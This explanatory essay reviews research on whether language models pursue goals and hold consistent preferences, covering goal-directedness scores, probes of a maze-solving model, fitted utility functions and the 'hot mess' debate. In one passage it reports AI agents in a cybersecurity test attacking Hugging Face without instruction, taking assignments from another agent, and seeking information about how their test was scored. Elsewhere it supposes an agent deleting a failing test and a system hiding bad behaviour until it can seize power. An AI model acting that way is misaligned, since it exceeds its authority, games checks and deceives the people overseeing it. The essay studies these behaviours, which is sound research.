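The question is harder for language models because developers first train them on a huge amount of text, then in several stages with different rewards. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* points out that developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short and finish promptly, which could conflict with a user's request for slow, careful work. Levine wrote in September 2026 that a theory able to predict a system's effective goals from its training would be an important advance.

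Training leaves traces that researchers can detect. Xu and Rivera gave a language model extra training on maths problems in two ways, scoring one version on every token of an answer and the other on a single token chosen at random. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two versions by their internal activity. The classifier also worked on models trained with a different set of problems, and it placed models scored on ten tokens between the two. Xu and Rivera hoped that scoring few tokens would resemble a reward for reaching a few distant states. The analogy is loose, since a randomly chosen token isn't an outcome that a model could plan for. The classifier detected a difference in training method, which isn't enough to identify a goal.

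### Abilities that models leave unused

The score in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* is meant to separate effort from ability. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, on tasks with three, four or five toy blocks. They scored each model's goal-directedness, GD, as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

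Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of four blocks, and each block's height is equally likely to be anything from 5 to 10 centimetres. A tower of two random blocks averages 15 centimetres, and a tower of the two tallest averages 17. One model measures blocks perfectly when that is its only task, so it could average 17, but its towers average 16. It scores (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5. Another model measures so badly that 16 is the highest average it could reach, and it reaches it. This model scores 1 because it used its abilities fully, even though its towers are no taller on average than the first model's.

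There were four tasks:

- Information Gathering: build the tallest two-block tower, using a measuring tool with random errors. The model can measure as often as it likes.
- Cognitive Effort: given the exact heights, say how to divide all the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
- Plan and Execute: work out the same division and then build it, while 20 per cent of actions turn into random ones and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt.
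- Combined: do all of this without being told the heights.

The researchers also tested each ability separately, for instance by asking a model only for the height of one block. They used its errors to simulate how well it would do on the full task if it measured as accurately as it had in the separate test.

Most of the models scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, but even they seemed to score slightly below 1 on Information Gathering and the Combined task, though the margins of error were too wide to be sure. The most common failing was taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task.

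In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got 9.65, 5.26, 10.17, 10.29 and 11.32 centimetres. No block was taller than 10 centimetres, so at least three of these readings were too high. The model wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it built the towers without doing so, and they weren't the best possible. The tool's typical error was a tenth of a block's height, or about 1 centimetre for the tallest blocks. Averaging nine readings would have cut that to a third of a centimetre.

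A model's score could be higher or lower than its task performance would suggest. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high on it because they built as well in the full task as they did when they only had to build. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when that was their only task, but they did no better than the other models on the full task, so they scored lower.

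The length of a conversation can't fully explain why models fall short of their abilities. When researchers led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single long conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to organise the steps themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed well below what its abilities allowed.

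The models came in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly general about each model, but it is less clear what. A model that stops measuring early might be pursuing the stated goal weakly, or it might also have a trained tendency to finish quickly. The researchers acknowledge this ambiguity and compare the models with people, who also weigh a task against the effort it takes. The score covers only the goal in the instructions, so a low score shouldn't reassure anyone worried about other goals.

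The test also works only if a model understands how the steps fit together, since a poor result could otherwise come from bad planning. The researchers found that the models nearly always understood this, although some needed a hint that their first division of the blocks might not be the best. The researchers had to leave out models trained to reason at length, which kept making up the results of their own actions. Newer agents complete far longer tasks, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the method would still be useful for testing newer agents.

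### A key that opens nothing

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. It tests GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, on square grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. The model receives a text picture of the whole grid, including walls and a goal square, and chooses one step at a time. The researchers compare its steps with the shortest routes to the goal.

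Its steps were optimal 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent of the time on the largest. Walls mattered even more. Every step was optimal on grids without walls, but only two-thirds were optimal in mazes. Reflecting the grid, rotating it by 90 degrees, or exchanging the start and the goal made no statistically significant difference. This is good evidence against a simple habit like the one that might explain the coin experiment, because a program that always went right would do badly when the grid was rotated.

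The researchers then added a key. In one kind of grid, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, so the model had to fetch the key first. Another kind had no door, so the key was useless. A third kind had two equally short routes with a useless key on one of them, and they compared it with an otherwise identical grid that had no key.

| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
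| Locked door, key needed | 100% | 100% |
| No door, key useless | 98.9% | 17.0% |
| Two routes, useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| Two routes, no key | 75.5% | n/a |

When the key was necessary, the model treated it as a means to the goal in every run. On the grids with no door, where the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Although 97 per cent of all steps were optimal, three-quarters of the wrong steps on these grids were towards the key. When two routes were equally good, the model took the one with the key about two-thirds of the time.

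The researchers suggest that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions didn't fully override this. If so, the case of the useless key resembles the coin experiment but has a different cause. The coin-seeking program went wrong because its reward fitted two goals equally well. The language model's attraction to the key may come from human writing about games, without anyone having rewarded it for collecting keys, in which case a developer who checked only the rewards would miss it.

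The evidence does not establish that the model wants keys. It ignored the key in 83 per cent of runs when there was no door, and a weak association could influence some of its steps without the model predicting what getting the key would lead to.

### Reading a map out of the network

The researchers looked for a represented objective by training probes, small separate programs used to detect information in a network's internal activity. A probe took the activity from a middle layer and the coordinates of a square, and predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing.

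A probe with a hidden layer classified roughly 70 per cent of squares correctly. On the 11 by 11 grids it reached 76 per cent, while a simpler, linear probe reached only 39 per cent. The probe with a hidden layer nearly always marked the goal's true position, but it also marked several neighbouring squares. Its single best guess was less than two steps from the goal on average, even on the largest grids. It was worse at finding walls than at finding the goal.

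The researchers found that, averaged over the grid sizes, 58 per cent of the steps that were wrong on the real grid were right on the model's own inaccurate map. They conclude that many mistakes come from the inaccurate map and not from a lack of goal-directedness. The idea is sensible, but the figure is hard to interpret. There are only four possible steps, and often two of them are equally good, so some wrong steps would be right by chance on a map with the goal slightly out of place. On most grids, the model's steps also fitted the real grid better than the map.

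Other probes tested for plans. The model writes out its reasoning before answering. A probe could predict the next step 42 per cent of the time from the model's activity before the reasoning and 66 per cent of the time from its activity afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The earlier activity was better for predicting the next five steps in a row, with all five right 7 per cent of the time. Random guessing would get all five right about once in a thousand attempts, but that baseline is easy to beat because a route across an open grid often repeats the same step. A larger probe did no better overall, which is some evidence that the probes were reading plans and not working out the routes themselves. The map also became harder to read after the reasoning, possibly because the network's activity had shifted from representing where things were to representing what to do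 next.

A represented objective has to help produce behaviour. A probe can't establish that, because a network may contain information that doesn't influence its output. The researchers therefore replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a grid in which they had moved the agent or the goal. If the replaced part guided the model, the model should then have moved as if it were on the other grid. Replacing a single layer at the places where the probes had read the map didn't change the model's steps. The steps changed only when the researchers replaced every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it answers. Replacing every layer where the model reads the grid is close to giving it a different grid, so the result provides little evidence about which part of the network holds the goal.

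Even if a model encodes where the goal is, it may not have reaching it as an objective. The Othello model encoded the board without needing to win, and GPT-OSS-20B would probably encode the goal square if asked only to describe the grid. Researchers could test for an objective by telling the model to reach the square in some runs and avoid it in others. The model's map of the grid should stay the same. If something else in the network differed between the two kinds of run, and altering it changed the model's steps, it would be a much better candidate for an objective.

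The probes give fairly good evidence that the model encodes roughly where the goal is and some of its own next steps. They give very little evidence of a represented objective in the sense that Hubinger and colleagues require, with an internal search guided by an explicit goal. The looser standard of Ngo, Chan and Mindermann lets both the goal and the predictions be implicit, but it still requires the model to choose its steps by predicting where they lead. The decoded plans suggest that the model does this but don't establish it.

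### Whether a model has desires

Some people think that software can't have goals and that any goal belongs to the person using it. Levine accepts this view for calculators and compilers but thinks it is becoming less useful for AI agents. For example, when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

An incident in July 2026 makes it even harder to trace every goal to a user. Hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although their instructions didn't call for it. According to Levine, another AI agent supplied the goal of hacking the site. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. They found that one agent sent hundreds of assignments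 to others, and that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced back to it.

Levine's description is too simple, though. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. Only 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour, while 97 wanted information about how their own test was scored. Nobody checked the classification in detail, but it suggests that some agents took on a goal from another agent, and that for most of them the attack mainly served an objective they already had.

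Whether taking on a goal amounts to wanting something is a philosophical question. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have approached it through interpretationism, a view close to Dennett's, on which a system has the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of its behaviour, so there is no need to find a desire inside the network. On this view, it is reasonable to say that GPT-OSS-20B wants to reach the goal square, because that desire predicts most of its steps, still fits its behaviour when the grid is rotated, and explains why it fetches a key when there is a door. Its detours for a useless key are harder to interpret. An observer could attribute a second, weaker desire for keys or call the detours mistakes, which is the same choice we faced with Sam's cake.

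Rajcic and Søgaard think that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, either from behaviour or from a network's internal activity. Their complaint that goals are too loosely specified applies especially to language models, because people state these models' goals in ordinary words. Suppose an agent is told to fix a program so that all its tests pass. Its goal may be to pass the tests, to produce a working program or to satisfy the user, and it would usually run the same commands in all three cases.

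As with the mouse and its cheese, past behaviour is consistent with more than one goal. But the three goals don't all predict the same behaviour when the agent can delete a test that keeps failing. An agent that cares only about passing tests will delete it, and one that cares about a working program won't. Behavioural tests can therefore rule out goals that predict the agent's behaviour badly, but several goals will always remain.

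*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites a proof by Bellot and colleagues (2025) that differences between an agent's internal model and its real environment limit what anyone can infer about its goals from behaviour. This limit is the best reason to combine behavioural tests with probes, even if the maps recovered by the probes are blurred.

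Philosophers who follow Davidson hold that a desire has to cause the action in the right way, so a good fit is not enough for them. They give more weight to the failed attempts to change the model's steps by altering one layer than to any number of successful predictions. Those attempts were preliminary, and better methods may find the cause. Until they do, a Davidsonian has little reason to credit the model with a desire for the goal square, while an interpretationist already has enough reason, though the two could agree about the results of every experiment so far.

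Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues also reject the question, but on different grounds. In a 2025 article they argued that large AI models are cultural and social technologies that, like a library, let people use what others have written. This describes a base model well but is less convincing for an agent working alone on a task that would take a person more than a day, because the agent, unlike a library, can change its approach when its first attempt fails.

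A weakness of interpretationism is that the desires it attributes have to stay reasonably steady. If a model favours one outcome in one conversation and the opposite in the next, no single set of desires will explain both choices well.

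## Whether language models have one consistent set of preferences

An AI agent can be good at both fixing programs and booking flights without having preferences that last from one task to the next. Arguments that AI could be dangerous usually depend on it having such preferences. Some researchers look for them by asking a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checking whether one utility function fits its answers. Others give a model the same task many times and check whether it fails in the same way each time. So far, models have looked fairly consistent in their choices but not in how they fail.

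### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put together 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and an asteroid striking the Earth. They showed a model two of these at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options. They tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

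There are nearly 125,000 possible pairs, so they asked about only some of them, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in value or had featured in few comparisons. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. Suppose the kayak has a mean of 1.0, a pet parrot has a mean of 0.4, and each has a variance of 0.18. The difference of 0.6, divided by √0.36, is 1, so the language model should choose the kayak 84 per cent of the time. If utilities fitted to some comparisons also predict the others, a single ranking describes the choices well.

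More capable models had more consistent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. As scores rose, models chose more decisively and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. The chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A) fell below 1 per cent for the largest models, compared with 25 per cent if every choice were a coin toss. The larger models also valued a gamble at closer to the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires.

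The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities describe more than a habit of answering "A" or "B", though the models were still only stating preferences.

The best-known results are exchange rates between lives. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. To get such figures, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives in each group:

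U(N) = a ln N + b.

If two groups have the same a, one life in the favoured group is worth e^(difference in b / a) lives in the other. A tenfold exchange rate requires a difference in b of 2.3 when a = 1, but only 0.23 when a = 0.1. If the two variances add up to 1, a model with a difference of 0.23 would choose the favoured group only 59 per cent of the time when the numbers of lives were equal. So a slight preference can make a model that mostly ignores numbers seem to have an extreme exchange rate. The bias may be real, but "ten lives for one" suggests a more deliberate judgement than the choices alone can show.

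### Order, wording and having to choose

When GPT-4o had no strong preference between two outcomes, it often answered "A" regardless of which outcome was listed first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way to express indifference when the prompt requires a choice. Averaging over both orders turns a constant "A" into an even split, and it made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices not used in the fit. This supports their interpretation, but a habit of answering "A" in difficult cases would average out the same way.

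An even split could also mean either indifference or a gap in preferences, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. The prompt requires an answer and the fitted model gives every outcome a number, so the fitted preferences are complete even if the language model's own preferences aren't. Researchers could tell indifference from a gap by adding a small bonus to one option, like the extra dollar with the egg.

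Wording seems to be a smaller problem. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, including Korean, introduced typing errors, rephrased the questions, changed the option labels and put the questions after long software engineering logs. The rankings stayed similar, so the preferences probably don't come from one English phrase, though they ran these checks on only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

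### One ranking or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested more thoroughly for inconsistency in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They gave seven open-weight models every possible pair of items within each of four sets of 50. Depending on the set, the models had to choose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the US city with more people or the isotope with the longer half-life.

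Chawla and colleagues tested a rule that must hold if all of a model's choices come from one ranking plus the same kind of random noise for every item. If a model picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. Nearly every combination of model and task broke this rule by more than chance could explain. The violations remained when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

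A language model can fail the test and still fit the formula in *Utility Engineering*, because Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ between outcomes. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 15.5. The formula then predicts that the model will choose A over B 84 per cent of the time but A over C only 69 per cent, which breaks the rule even though there is only one ranking. However, the formula can't produce a circle of majority choices like GPT-OSS 20B's, whatever the variances.

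Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several consistent rankings and uses one or another at random. Mixing consistent rankings can produce circular preferences, as with the adviser who chose a meeting place according to where she was teaching. They fitted up to five rankings per model and calculated the effective number of rankings, which is 1 if the model uses only one and 2 if it uses two equally often. For the runaway car, this number ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.57 for human answers. In most cases, the mixture predicted pairs left out of the fit at least as well as a single ranking did, and it improved most on the runaway car and the half-lives.

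Chawla and colleagues describe the models as a "parliament of thoughts", with different members holding different values. But it also took several rankings to describe the models' answers about city populations, which don't depend on values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver 41st among the 50 cities in its main ranking, but third in two others with a combined weight of 41 per cent. They attribute this to confusion about particular cities. Similar confusion could explain some of the moral choices, and they haven't checked the rankings against the models' written reasoning or internal activity.

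The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. It is much easier to rank a kayak above an asteroid strike than to put 50 jokes in order. Chawla and colleagues also used fairly small models and a stricter test. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the runaway car, which fits the claim that more capable models are more consistent, but its effective number of rankings for jokes was 3.12.

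Researchers can also find inconsistencies by asking a model for amounts instead of choices. If a model judges that someone would pay $30 for one mug and $20 for another, it should also judge that they would pay $10 to swap the second for the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested judgements like these and concluded that a single utility function can't faithfully summarise them. The judgements concern a person's preferences, not the model's own, so the result is mainly a warning to developers who want a model to work out what a user values.

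### Preferences that don't affect the work

A consistent ranking matters for safety only if it influences what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the paired choices with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The outcomes were political policies and lives saved across different countries, religions and animal species. Utilities fitted to some of the choices predicted 94.4 per cent of the rest, and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination of model and outcome type.

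Zhou and Ackerman then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor had promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the two entries without seeing the promise. Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the models could do better or worse and that the judges would notice.

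| Change to the prompt | How often the judges preferred the changed version | Clear improvements, out of 28 pairings of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of low-ranked | 51.2% | 0 |
| Added plea for effort | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% | not applicable |

Zhou and Ackerman report that highly ranked outcomes didn't improve the models' work compared with no outcome at all. This is harder to reconcile with consistent preferences than equal effort for high- and low-ranked outcomes would be. A low-ranked outcome was often still a good one, such as saving lives in a country lower on the list, and a person might prefer one charity to another but work equally hard for both. The models may not have believed that a sponsor existed, though the promise of a harmful outcome did make their work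 worse. Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, so the effect may come from that training and not from a general ranking.

This is good evidence against treating a fitted utility function as a list of things a model will work for, though it doesn't show that the preferences never matter. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks. Preferences may therefore matter more when a model has to choose or recommend something than when it has to try harder.

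### When inconsistency is a fault

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) asks whether a language model that contradicts itself is irrational. A person who believes both that Paris is in France and that it isn't is irrational. A toaster is arational, the paper's term for things to which the standards of rationality don't apply.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether a language model has beliefs that ought to be consistent depends on how developers trained it. A belief is supposed to be true, so a false belief is defective even if it is useful. A base model's internal states are only supposed to help it predict text, and a false state can do that well if the text contains the same falsehood. The researchers conclude that these states aren't beliefs, even if they represent the world. But if developers then reward truthful answers, being true becomes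 part of the states' purpose, and the states can become beliefs that ought to be consistent.

On this view, a base model makes no mistake if it describes Denver as a huge city when continuing one web page and as a small one when continuing another, but an assistant trained to be truthful would be making a mistake if it did the same. The case of the athlete and the old woman is less clear. Hofweber and colleagues discuss only beliefs and leave desires for later work. No fact comparable to a city's population settles whom a car should hit, so someone would have to say what a model's preferences are supposed to achieve before judging whether its choice is a mistake.

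### Failures that scatter

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubted that greater intelligence brings greater consistency. Acting only to maximise one utility function is a very strong constraint, and *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argues that it gets harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex. To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein asked one group to rank animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. The second group tended to give lower coherence rankings to those the first group had ranked as more intelligent.

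Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, with Sohl-Dickstein among them, replaced opinions with measurements. They ask a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its answers vary but average out to the correct one.

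Suppose two models take the same ten-question test many times, with five options per question, and both get 40 per cent of their answers wrong. The steady model gives the same answer to each question every time, with six right and four wrong. The scattered model picks the right answer to each question 60 per cent of the time and each of the four wrong options 10 per cent of the time.

To calculate the shares, we write each answer as a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. A wrong answer then differs from the right one in two places, so its squared error is 2, and both models have an average squared error of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.

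- Steady model: its answers to a given question never vary, so the variance is 0 and its error-incoherence is 0.
- Scattered model: its average answer is 0.6 for the right option and 0.1 for each wrong one. The squared bias is 0.4² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.2, which leaves a variance of 0.6, so its error-incoherence is 0.6 / 0.8, or 75 per cent.

Hägele and colleagues tried three versions of the measure, including this one, and all three gave similar results. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025. The tasks were MMLU questions, graduate-level science questions from GPQA, real software bugs from SWE-bench, and safety questions, such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals.

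On every task, errors were more scattered when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficult questions produce longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer than usual reasoning had much more scattered errors than the others, although both groups were about equally accurate. Telling a model to reason for longer slightly reduced the scatter for every model except Sonnet 4.

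Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, but size had no consistent effect on the share of error that was scatter. As models grew, that share fell on easy questions and stayed the same or rose on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a simple optimiser, a program that takes steps towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. They then let each network take its own steps and measured how far from the lowest point it finished. Larger networks finished closer, but bias fell faster than variance as network size increased. The researchers infer that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. However, the bowl has only one lowest point, so the networks had little opportunity to learn a wrong goal in the way the coin-seeking program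 did.

### Whether scatter means there is no goal

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026) objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that their measure of incoherence has little to do with what people normally mean by the word. It measures only what share of a model's error is scattered rather than consistent, so a model that almost never failed could still score close to 1, the most incoherent score, if its few failures were scattered. A broken program that always gives the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent.

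The objection is sound, and it applies to bias as well as scatter. The mouse with a blocked nose finds the cheese only half the time, but it still wants cheese. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia makes a consistent error, but nobody would say it was pursuing Sydney. So scatter can come from pursuing a clear goal poorly, and bias can come from ignorance. RobertM similarly argues that the small networks missed the lowest point because they couldn't reach it, not because they had a different goal.

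Part of the scatter may also come from the questions. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short argument can make only one or two answers to a question look plausible, while a long one can justify several. If so, longer attempts would disagree more with each other, whichever model made them. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* instead predicts that most of the scatter comes from models losing track of something they read earlier. It proposes repeating the important information just before the model decides. If that fixed the error, the model had the right goal but had lost track of the information.

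One of the paper's authors replied under RobertM's post that "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The authors revised the paper and their blog post, which now describes the relationship between intelligence and scatter as inconsistent. In a further reply, an author apologised for the hastily written blog post but defended the measure, arguing that developers work hard to reduce total error but do little to change how it divides into bias and variance, so more capable models needn't fail more consistently. The author also argued that measured trends in AI often continue from small systems to large ones, and are a better guide to very capable systems than thought experiments.

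David Johnston, another commenter, gave a better reason to think the measure is relevant. A system affected by goal misgeneralisation should fail consistently, as the coin-seeking program did, so mostly scattered failures are evidence against goal misgeneralisation. Johnston still called the results "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI, which seems right. The tests had known correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can measure about open-ended or hidden goals. A system that behaved well until it had a chance to seize power would make few errors during testing, and those might well be scattered.

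Incoherence doesn't make a system safe, either. Another commenter pointed out that an agent less coherent than its rivals can still overpower them if it is intelligent enough. People may be less single-minded than nematode worms, but they are much more dangerous to other animals. The commenter also thought the survey partly measured how simple something's aims were, which is why a thermostat could seem more coherent than Google.

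### How a model can have steady preferences and scattered failures

Both lines of work can be right, because they measure different things. A person can have firm views about where to go on holiday and still make a different mistake every time they add up the cost. *Utility Engineering* also averages repeated answers, which removes much of the scatter that *The Hot Mess of AI* measures. Hägele and colleagues found that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged. If the scattered model in the example above averaged ten answers, its variance would fall from 0.6 to 0.06 and its error-incoherence from 75 to about 23 per cent.

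A model's preferences can be consistent on average but inconsistent in a single run. Suppose a model chooses A over B, B over C and A over C, each 70 per cent of the time. Its majority choices form a consistent ranking, but if someone asks each question only once, the three answers will form a circle 21 per cent of the time. This matters because a single run is what a user gets, or a company that has given the model control of something important.

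It therefore matters whether a model is consistent within a run. Researchers could test this by asking it to make hundreds of comparisons in one conversation and repeating the test in many others. If each conversation followed a single ranking but the rankings differed between conversations, the model would have a stable objective for as long as a conversation lasted. For an agent that works for days, that could be long enough to do harm. If the model's preferences were circular within each conversation, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, that would suggest it had no stable ranking even then. According to the reply that proposed "cross-sample error-consistency", the paper hadn't studied whether errors within a single run are correlated.

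Another useful experiment would combine the two methods. Researchers could fit a utility function to a model's choices, give the model long tasks with many ways to fail, and compare its failures with the function's ranking of outcomes. If the failures tended to produce outcomes that the model ranked highly, even when nobody had asked for them, the fitted utilities would describe something the model pursues. If the failures had no connection with the ranking, the utilities would be a poor guide to how the model fails, even if they accurately predicted its answers to questions about its preferences.
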